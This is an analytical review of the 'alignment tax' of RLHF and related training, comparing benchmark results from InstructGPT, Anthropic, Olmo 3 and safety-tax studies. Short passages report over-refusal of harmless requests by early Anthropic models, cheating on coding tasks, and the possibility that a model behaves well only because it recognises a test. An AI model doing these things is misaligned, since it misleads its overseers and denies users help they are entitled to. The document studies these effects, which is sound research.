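Developers can also directly reward the qualities they want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good answer should do and which mistakes it should avoid.

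The reward here reflected how well an answer met criteria the researchers had written in advance. In RLHF, the reward comes from human comparisons, which can favor qualities that nobody has put into words. The paper doesn't specify who or what applied the written criteria during training.

The new conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The researchers compared the resulting model with a baseline that started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard mixture. They used 53 tests of deception, cheating, safety and health advice, each with its own grading method, such as criteria written by doctors for some of the health tests.

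The new model scored higher on 44 of the 53 tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

The improvement also transferred between subjects. A model given additional training only on health conversations beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, including several unrelated to health. On coding tasks designed to encourage cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still gave better health advice. The models therefore learned more than rules for particular subjects, though the training and the tests may reward some of the same general habits, such as admitting uncertainty.

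A further experiment showed that the reward mattered more than the conversations. The researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the chosen traits. The resulting model didn't improve significantly on any of 10 representative tests, while the model rewarded for those traits improved significantly on 7.

Part of the gain came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To see whether this explained the results, the researchers also compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those tests measured the trained traits themselves, and without them the average gain is about 0.06. On tests of scheming and deceptive reasoning,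 the models scored almost the same once refusals were excluded.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also report capability scores:

| Test | Baseline | Model trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering were statistically significant, and the other two weren't. None of the four scores fell, so the study found no alignment tax relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning had already reduced the model's performance. It also doesn't include a human win rate, so it can't show whether people would prefer the new model, particularly since that model refuses more often.

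### Whether satisfying raters amounts to alignment

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) review the weaknesses of RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of more than 250 papers. In their post introducing the survey, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, they explain that they wrote it because RLHF had become the default way to align leading models, but little public work had set out its problems systematically.

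High ratings don't establish alignment, partly because raters can't speak for everyone a model affects, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. For most of the project, OpenAI selected its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. Those customers might also want things that are bad for their own users, such as a chatbot that keeps people on a website for as long as possible. The labellers couldn't see where an answer would appear, so they had little chance of noticing such a conflict.

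Raters also can't penalise mistakes they don't notice, as with the history of "gaol". Raters with more expertise would catch more of these mistakes, but catching them becomes harder as models take on work that few people can check.

A deeper difficulty is that good behaviour may not reveal a model's aims. A model might answer well because it is trying to help, or because it has learned what earns approval. The two kinds of model would have the same win rate on questions that raters can judge, but they could behave very differently when nobody can check the answer.

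The later experiments strengthen parts of this objection. Li and colleagues found that training on general preferences could make small models less truthful and more likely to reveal private information. In the OpenAI experiment, rewarding general helpfulness did not significantly improve alignment, even on conversations designed to test it.

Ouyang and colleagues reply that they aimed only to align a model to one specific group. They don't claim that their labellers, researchers or customers were the right group, and they say no model could satisfy everyone at once. One option they suggest is to let each group use a model trained on its own preferences, though that model could still affect people outside the group.

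Ouyang and colleagues also defend working on existing models, though they accept that some problems would arise only with superhuman ones. Experiments on real systems show which methods fail, and several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people use RLHF as a component. The book-summarising project was an early attempt at such supervision, since its labellers judged short steps instead of whole books.

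This is a good defence of RLHF as a tool, and the drop in invented facts is a real benefit, but a win rate still doesn't measure alignment. The OpenAI results suggest that explicitly rewarding honesty and other traits could partly address this. Someone then has to choose the traits, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say this choice should involve public deliberation.

Testing a model against explicit criteria measures its behaviour but doesn't establish what it is aiming at. A model could also behave well because it recognises a test. To reduce that risk, Jagadeesh and colleagues based 16 of their 53 tests on real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model beat the baseline on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across the full set. They also found that training made good behaviour harder to override, though far from impossible. When they added instructions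 to give bad medical advice before health questions, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336.

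## Measuring benchmark loss: the InstructGPT results

Ouyang and colleagues ran standard language tests on GPT-3 and on the models from later stages of training, which showed roughly at which stage each loss arose. After plain PPO, the 175-billion-parameter model scored a fifth to a third lower than GPT-3 on reading and translation. The PPO-ptx version, which also trained on some of GPT-3's original training text, avoided most of that loss when the prompt included examples.

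### The tests and their scores

Eight of the tests are useful for tracing the loss:

- **SQuADv2:** answer a question about a paragraph, or reply "Not in background" if the paragraph doesn't contain the answer.
- **DROP:** answer a question that takes some reasoning about a passage, such as which age group is the second largest.
- **QuAC:** answer a series of linked questions about a passage.
- **French–English translation:** translate a French sentence into English.
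- **HellaSwag:** pick the most sensible of four continuations of a short description.
- **RTE:** decide whether a conclusion follows from a passage.
- **WSC:** work out which noun a pronoun refers to, as in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry".
- **SST:** decide whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative.

SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC use a score called F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one:

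F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's answer + words in the correct answer)

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a question about where the band One Direction is from. The correct answer is "London, England", and the model's answer begins "One Direction are from London, England". The answers share two words, so F1 is 4/8, or 0.5, although the model is right. Exact match, a stricter score, is zero.

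The translation score, BLEU, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. The other four scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

On HellaSwag, RTE and SST, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. On the other five tests, the model wrote an answer, which the researchers cut off at the first line break.

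These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples, all on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| QuAC | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| French–English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
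| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| WSC | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| SST | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

### Where the losses came from

Subtracting neighbouring columns gives an estimate of each stage's effect. On SQuADv2, imitation training (SFT) lowered the score by 3.85 points from GPT-3's, and reinforcement learning (PPO) lowered it by another 13.95 points. Adding pretraining text raised it by 17.98 points, so PPO-ptx finished 0.18 points above GPT-3.

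| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Adding pretraining text | Overall change from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −3.85 | −13.95 | +17.98 | +0.18 |
| DROP | +0.58 | −8.07 | +5.56 | −1.93 |
| QuAC | +3.39 | −12.77 | +10.99 | +1.61 |
| French–English | −4.86 | −8.49 | +10.18 | −3.17 |
| HellaSwag | −5.0 | +1.8 | +6.1 | +2.9 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for about 78% of plain PPO's loss on SQuADv2 and 64% in translation. It accounts for the whole loss on DROP and QuAC, because imitation had slightly raised those scores. On HellaSwag, imitation caused the loss.

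This split is only approximate, because PPO didn't start from the SFT model in the table. That model was trained on the human-written answers for 16 passes, while PPO's starting model was trained on them for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The starting model may have kept more of GPT-3's ability, in which case reinforcement learning lowered scores more than these figures show. Starting from this model may also explain the small gain on HellaSwag.

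The baseline matters in translation, as it did on QuAC. InstructGPT scored 1.69 points above the SFT model but 3.17 below GPT-3. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measures losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, so by its method the translation result would count as a gain.

PPO scored lower than SFT on all five tests that required a written answer, and slightly higher on the three that only required a choice. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changed how the model wrote its answers, and did less damage to what it knew. I wouldn't rely too much on this pattern, because at 6 billion parameters PPO also scored lower than SFT on two of the three choice tests, RTE and SST. Longer answers also can't explain the drop on WSC, where a longer answer still counted as correct if it contained the right one.

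### Scores without examples

Without worked examples in the prompt, the results look worse for InstructGPT:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| QuAC | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 | 41.60 |
| French–English | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

On DROP, plain PPO lost 14.45 points, of which 11.74 (81%) were already lost by the end of imitation training. Adding pretraining text recovered only 2.15 points. On SQuADv2, it recovered 16.17 of the 20.62 points that plain PPO had lost.

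The prompts may explain the difference. Even in this version of the test, a SQuADv2 or QuAC prompt can include earlier questions about the same paragraph and their answers, which show how short an answer should be. The DROP prompt contains only an instruction, the passage and one question.

Imitation may have mainly made the model lose GPT-3's habit of answering briefly. If so, the pretraining text restored its ability to continue a pattern but not that habit. The few-shot scores fit this explanation, since PPO-ptx came within 2 points of GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt included examples.

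### Tasks that improved

InstructGPT's largest gain was on RTE, where it beat GPT-3 by 15.1 points with examples in the prompt and 10.5 without. A typical RTE question is whether a reader can reasonably conclude from a passage that maglev trains are in commercial use. This resembles an ordinary request, so training to follow instructions may have helped.

RTE has only 277 questions, so the larger gain is about 42 more correct answers. On a test this small, the particular choice of questions could easily shift a score by 3 points, but is unlikely to shift it by 15. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, so its smaller gain of 2.9 points is also fairly reliable. On WSC, which has 104 questions, InstructGPT got one fewer right than GPT-3, which is no real difference, while plain PPO got 15 fewer right.

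### How PPO-ptx works

PPO-ptx adds a third term to the usual objective:

average reward − β × KL(π, ref) + γ × average log π(pretraining text)

The last term rewards the policy for predicting GPT-3's original training text. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. In plain PPO, γ is zero. Reward points and log-probabilities are on different scales, so a coefficient of 27.8 doesn't make pretraining 28 times as important as the reward.

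The policy also trained on eight pretraining examples for every answer it wrote, which doubled the training time. With four examples per answer, the policy often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. Preliminary runs with 32 examples per answer got better ratings from people but took several times as long.

Ouyang and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or above eliminated the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward fell as the coefficient rose, but people's ratings hardly depended on its exact value. Adding pretraining text also made little difference to how often labellers preferred the model, though it required considerable extra computing.

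The researchers tried out the coefficient on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recovery on those two tests could overstate how well the method works. The other tests are better evidence that it works more widely. When prompts included examples, the method restored 11 points on QuAC and 10 in translation.

The size of the loss also depends on when training stops. In three runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, the researchers extended training from 256,000 to 512,000 answers. The model at first scored higher than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, but with more training it scored slightly lower.

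### Why a stronger KL penalty didn't repair the loss

A simpler remedy would be to raise β, which holds the policy closer to the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term. They used GPT-3 as the reference so that the penalty would pull the policy towards a model without the benchmark losses.

Even with β at 2.0, 100 times the default, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The results were similar when the reference was the model that PPO started from.

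The likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. The policy can drift far on other kinds of text, such as a reading test, with little effect on the penalty. Pretraining text covers a much wider range, so training on it protects abilities that customers' prompts seldom exercise. A low KL divergence on the training prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities.

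This experiment is limited because it covers one fairly small model, and the policy had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty had to undo earlier changes as well as prevent new ones. A large enough penalty, with enough training, should in principle turn the policy back into GPT-3, but it would also undo the training that people liked. When the researchers varied β in PPO-ptx, ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

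### How much of the loss is a matter of format

No single prompt format is fair to both a base model and an instruction-following one. A base model can't reliably answer a question without examples, so evaluators usually gave it three to eight or more, as Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. By early 2025 almost everyone tested instruction-following models without examples. OpenAI's evaluation library, *simple evals*, describes few-shot prompts as a carryover from testing base models. Lambert also cites a survey in which mismatched formatting lowered a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

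Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of format on a later version of InstructGPT. They asked it 301 factual questions, once with no examples and once with 64, and checked the answers themselves:

| Prompt | Exact match | F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.6% | 27.5 | 71.4% |
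| 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5 | 75.8% |

Adding examples raised F1 by 23 points, but the share of correct answers rose by only about 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from answers that matched the expected wording. The 23-point gain is larger than plain PPO's whole loss on SQuADv2.

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* found the same problem in answers based on supplied passages. People judged 961 of 1,200 answers from four instruction-following models to be correct. Those 961 answers had an average F1 of 0.45, and only 22% of them counted as correct under exact match.

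Both studies show that a low F1 score is poor evidence that a model has lost reading comprehension, but neither included a base model, so they can't show how much of InstructGPT's loss was only a change in wording. Long answers can also introduce real errors. Of the 86 answers that Kamalloo and colleagues judged wrong when InstructGPT was given no examples in its prompt, 47 contained claims that they couldn't trace to any source.

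More recent work has tested base models and their tuned versions with the same prompts. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 places. They sampled each model's answer 8 to 12 times, took the most common number, and accepted anything within 5% of the truth. The base version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 88% right. The instruction-tuned version got 59% when prompted as a chatbot and 58% when given the same unfinished sentences as the base model.

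The answers were numbers, so verbosity can't explain that gap. The base model produced the correct number in at least one sample for 95% of places, but the tuned model did so for only 69%. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model had forgotten facts, although it may only have become much less likely to produce them. The gap isn't typical, since it was only 8 points for both the previous generation of Gemma at the same size and a model from Mistral. These models' tuning involved more than RLHF, and the test doesn't separate the effects of the stages.

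Across a wider range of tasks, tuning can lower or raise scores. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of 18 models on 21 datasets, with examples in the prompts. For datasets tested in several formats, it used each model's best result, which reduces the influence of any one format. Tuning lowered the average score of nine models and raised that of the other nine. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 64.8 to 60.9, while Llama 3.3, at the same size, rose from 69.0 to 70.0.

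### How far to trust the InstructGPT figures

The table of results also includes two summarisation tests, one on news articles and one on Reddit posts, which I have left out because some of their published scores are clearly wrong. The two tests have identical scores to three decimal places for all 12 models, which is practically impossible for two different datasets. One row must be a copy of the other, and the table doesn't show which is genuine. The descriptions of both tests also mention French–English pairs as examples, which looks like another copying mistake.

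The paper's text also conflicts with its table on SQuADv2. According to the text, which refers to the results with examples, PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3. In the table, the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model scores higher than GPT-3 with examples (69.93 to 69.75) and lower without them (59.85 to 64.30). The 0.18-point lead is too small to matter, so the fairest reading is that PPO-ptx matched GPT-3 with examples and lost about 4.5 points without them.

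Only 2.6% of customers' prompts were questions about a supplied text, like those in SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC, and another 1.9% were requests to extract information. Translation was too rare to have its own category, and over 96% of the data was in English. Worse performance on these tests would barely affect an average customer, but it could matter a lot to a company that used GPT-3 to search or translate documents.

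OpenAI overstated its results when it announced at the launch of InstructGPT that it hadn't had to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests. Translation had got worse, and the score on DROP without examples had fallen by 12 points. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, later wrote more accurately in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that pretraining text had mostly but not entirely removed the losses.

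## How the loss varies with model size and training data

InstructGPT's losses came from one family of models trained on one set of data. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported nearly the opposite result. They wrote that the answer to whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities was "an almost-categorical no".

### Seven sizes of the same model

Bai and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They used RLHF to train each one to be helpful and harmless, then averaged its accuracy over seven tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects), Lambada, HellaSwag, three sets of science questions and TriviaQA.

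The small models lost accuracy, which the researchers call a "severe" alignment tax. When the prompt contained no examples, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved modestly on every test except TriviaQA. When it did contain examples, their accuracy stayed about the same.

Size may not be the only reason. Nearly all the comparisons were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on few replies like those small models produce. Training was also less stable for the small models. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less when they learn something new. Collecting separate comparisons for each size would help distinguish these explanations.

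The results for coding followed the same pattern, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. The researchers took models that had trained further on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF on conversations. They then used HumanEval, a test in which the model completes a Python function from a description and a program checks whether it works. RLHF made the small models worse and the large ones better. (Training on the 3-billion-parameter model was too unstable to include.)

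RLHF also makes a model's answers less varied. It could therefore raise the chance that the first attempt works while lowering the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does. Bai and colleagues tried ten combinations of sampling settings on the 52-billion-parameter models and compared the models using the best settings for each. The RLHF model did better at every number of attempts tested, from 1 to 100.

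However, the code model did slightly better with a suitable prompt and no RLHF than it did with RLHF. RLHF also did not help when the prompt contained buggy code, which tends to make a model write worse code.

### Why a larger model lost more

Large size alone does not prevent the loss. After training with plain PPO, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 7 to 18 points below GPT-3 on reading and translation, even with examples in the prompt.

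The choice of tests explains part of the difference. InstructGPT's largest losses were on tests where the model writes an answer and the score depends on its wording. Anthropic's tests only require choosing among given answers, except TriviaQA, which requires a written one.

HellaSwag was in both sets of tests. The plain PPO model scored below GPT-3 on it, while Anthropic's large models showed no drop. The PPO model's loss seems to have come from the imitation stage, which Anthropic skipped. Anthropic instead started RLHF from a model trained to behave as if every request followed a long prompt of example conversations.

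A stronger KL penalty probably doesn't explain the difference between the two companies' results, because Anthropic set its coefficient at 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The companies also used different base models, prompts and reward models, and neither varied these one at a time. The most likely causes are the type of test and the imitation stage, but this judgement rests on comparing two separate projects.

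OpenAI's next published comparison was closer to Anthropic's. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the GPT-4 base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI left out the written answers because it couldn't compare the two models fairly on them, so the result doesn't cover the kind of test on which InstructGPT lost most. RLHF did make GPT-4's confidence less reliable.

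Comparisons like this have become rare for leading closed models, whose developers generally publish scores only for the finished model, so outsiders can't work out how much the training reduced performance. Open-weight models are easier to study because many developers release the base model too. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers also released the versions from each later stage of training.

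### Stage by stage in an open model

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports scores after each of three stages: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the last stage, automatic checks supply the reward for mathematics, code and instruction-following, and a language model judges ordinary conversation. The institute made an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first.

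These are the Instruct scores. PopQA asks for facts, many of them obscure, and IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check:

| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: final | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
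| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

At each model size, DPO lowered only 2 of the 20 scores in the full results. The largest drop was 3.2 points, on safety. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved mathematics but reduced recall of facts. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6.6 points on PopQA, which left it below its SFT score. Repeated runs of PopQA typically differ by only about 0.2 points, so the drop isn't noise. The drop also fits Khalil and Mourad's finding that instruction-tuned models recalled fewer facts than their base models.

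For the Think models, DPO lowered 6 of 17 scores at 7 billion parameters and 3 of 17 at 32 billion, by at most 3.3 points. Fewer scores fell at the larger size, as Anthropic's results would predict, but two sizes are weak evidence, and the Instruct models show no such difference.

For Olmo's Think models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answers in the preference data, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. Olmo's preference data didn't record human choices, so the scores show how DPO can affect a modern model but not how much performance a model loses by satisfying human raters.

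The effect of the same data depends heavily on the training method. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, and its score fell on every test. Using DPO to contrast the same answers with the rejected ones raised the average to 72.9. This is probably because the preferred answers were worse than those the model had already learned from, but still much better than the rejected ones.

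The loss also depended on the mixture of training tasks. Reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone raised IFEval scores and lowered AlpacaEval scores. When the training also included mathematics, code and conversation, the model gained about as much on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score.

We can't tell from the report how much performance the models lost in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because it tests the base models on a separate set of benchmarks with different prompts. This gap matters because SFT caused most of InstructGPT's loss on DROP when the prompts contained no examples.

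### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Some losses come from conflicting aims in the training data. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share about helpfulness from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, with the rest about harmlessness. A model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance at predicting people's choices on the other. This makes sense for requests such as help planning a bank robbery, where the most helpful reply is also the most harmful, so a model trained only on helpfulness would score highest the reply that people judging harmlessness reject.

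Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved this problem, and larger reward models lost less accuracy when the mixture was uneven. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not worsen performance on helpfulness, harmlessness or summarization. The problem therefore seems specific to combining helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than a general effect of learning several things at once.

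The conflict also affected the assistants themselves. Many of Anthropic's early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues give two reasons:

- **Refusing is easy to learn.** A model only has to recognise a risky request and say that it can't answer. Being helpful takes much more skill.
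- **The data didn't show a better alternative.** Because workers in the harmlessness task picked the *more harmful* reply, the model learned what to avoid but seldom saw a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the user's mind.

As a result, the models were already about as harmless as the data could measure, but they could still become much more helpful. Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF.

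Ordinary benchmarks mostly fail to detect when a model refuses harmless requests, because exam questions rarely sound dangerous. People do notice these refusals, which lowered ratings more than any other fault in Hosking and colleagues' study.

### Adding refusals to the training examples

Supervised examples can also teach a model to refuse. The Olmo researchers measured the effect of safety examples by adding them to a small SFT mixture. They ran this test on models from the previous generation, OLMo 2:

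| Training mixture | Average score | Coding (HumanEval+) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, basic mixture | 29.0 | 23.2 | 61.7 |
| Instruct, with safety examples | 27.0 | 14.0 | 56.0 |
| Think, basic mixture | 39.2 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| Think, with safety examples | 40.9 | 31.7 | 40.9 |

The safety examples lowered the Instruct model's coding score by 9 points. But examples of following precise instructions lowered it almost as much, so the loss probably has little to do with refusals. Any data without code may have crowded out the coding examples.

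The Think model's average rose, partly because of a large gain in chat. Its safety examples included written-out reasoning, which may have helped, but the two mixtures also differed in other ways. Safety made up only about 4% of the examples in the final Think training data.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Losses can be much larger when the final stage of training covers only safety. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Tax* on s1.1-32B, a version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason at length before answering. That training had improved its reasoning but also made it far more willing to answer harmful questions.

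The researchers trained the model for five passes on 1,000 safety examples, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each harmful question comes with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning written by another model. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
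|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 31 points, to below where it had been before the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. AIME has just 30 questions, so SafeChain's loss there amounts to three more wrong answers, but accuracy also fell on the other two tests.

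The results were less consistent for two more reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered each one's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's score by only 1 point, perhaps because a related model had written the training examples, but it reduced that model's harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

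Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a model trained on 1,000 copies of the same short reasoning may learn to produce only short reasoning on any subject. Training another copy of the model on short, fixed reasoning about harmless questions would have tested this possibility. The study also used only imitation, so it doesn't measure how much RLHF reduces performance.

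*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, so short reasoning may not be the problem in itself.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data will "inevitably" cause, so the definition assumes that the loss occurs. The definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) is more useful because it counts a tax only if reasoning performance falls.

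Olmo 3 is a good reason to leave the question open. When its developers extended reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5 to 78.1. The training prompts covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no separate set for safety. However, the model lost 5 points on AlpacaEval.

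### Large losses on narrow tasks

Preference training can also damage one skill and leave a similar one almost untouched. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a November 2026 paper by independent researcher Ye Yuan, tracked performance on three narrow tasks through DPO training. Yuan used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned to answer questions about company filings.

The 647 preference pairs were synthetic. In 200 of them, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. In the other 447, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened copy without the figures and dates. Yuan added a term to the DPO loss that kept the preferred answers likely, and repeated the training eight times with different random seeds.

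| Task (160 questions each) | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company's ticker symbol, section and date | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Write a tool request in JSON, a structured data format | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

Yuan had decided in advance to count a task as preserved if its score stayed within 5 points, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Only extraction passed. The JSON task narrowly failed, mostly because the model put the wrong company in its requests. Sorting got worse in all eight runs, by 17 to 45 points. By the end, the model chose the wrong category about 26% of the time and failed to give a valid one about 11% of the time, often because it had invented its own.

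A scoring error could easily have been mistaken for a loss in performance. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was only 62% under strict matching, which treated "Item 1" and "1" as different answers. Correcting this raised the measured accuracy to 99%.

Yuan suggests that training on long analytical answers interfered most with a task whose answer is a label of a few words. But extraction also needs a short, fixed format, and performance on it held up. Extraction may have had an advantage, since at least 81 of its 160 questions involved the same company and section as a filing in the preference data. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

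The result is repeatable in this setup, but there's little reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere. Yuan trained one small model, adjusted only 0.034% of its parameters and used preferences that didn't come from people. Yuan didn't do a run without the extra term in the loss, so the term's effect is unknown. The practical lesson for someone who relies on a small model for a narrow task is to test that exact task after preference training.

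### Can the tax be negative?

The gains in Anthropic's large models suggest a more optimistic view. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that some alignment methods make a model more capable, so developers will want them for commercial reasons alone. Its main example is RLHF, which makes leading models less toxic. Every major laboratory has adopted it, including some that seem to care little about alignment. The essay also points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model.

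Several readers objected in the comments. One argued that "useful" and "aligned" are nearly the same measurement here, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. On this view, RLHF makes a model's abilities easier to use, and the essay counts that as a gain in ability. The same reader said that a real alignment tax would mean RLHF turning a base model that is hard to get work from, but occasionally brilliant with the right prompt, into one that reliably produces the work of a novice.

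Another reader questioned the comparison. People who rate answers usually reward helpfulness and good behaviour together. To measure how much capability is lost by training for good behaviour, the reader suggested comparing ordinary RLHF with RLHF for helpfulness alone, and expected the purely helpful model to be more capable. The essay's authors replied that RLHF changes much more than whether a model refuses, and that a method deserves credit if improving both qualities is part of how it works.

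The 2022 evidence mostly favours the usability explanation. RLHF made Anthropic's large models more accurate only when the prompt had no examples to show the model what to do. A good prompt also improved the code model slightly more than RLHF did, and RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's exam average. In these cases, RLHF seems to have saved users the work of writing a careful prompt.

Newer results are harder to explain that way. Olmo's DPO stage added 12 to 15 points on MATH to models that could already follow instructions, and it raised the Think models' chance of solving an AIME problem within 32 attempts. These gains look more like new ability, but they came from preference pairs chosen to teach reasoning and had little to do with making the models safe or honest.

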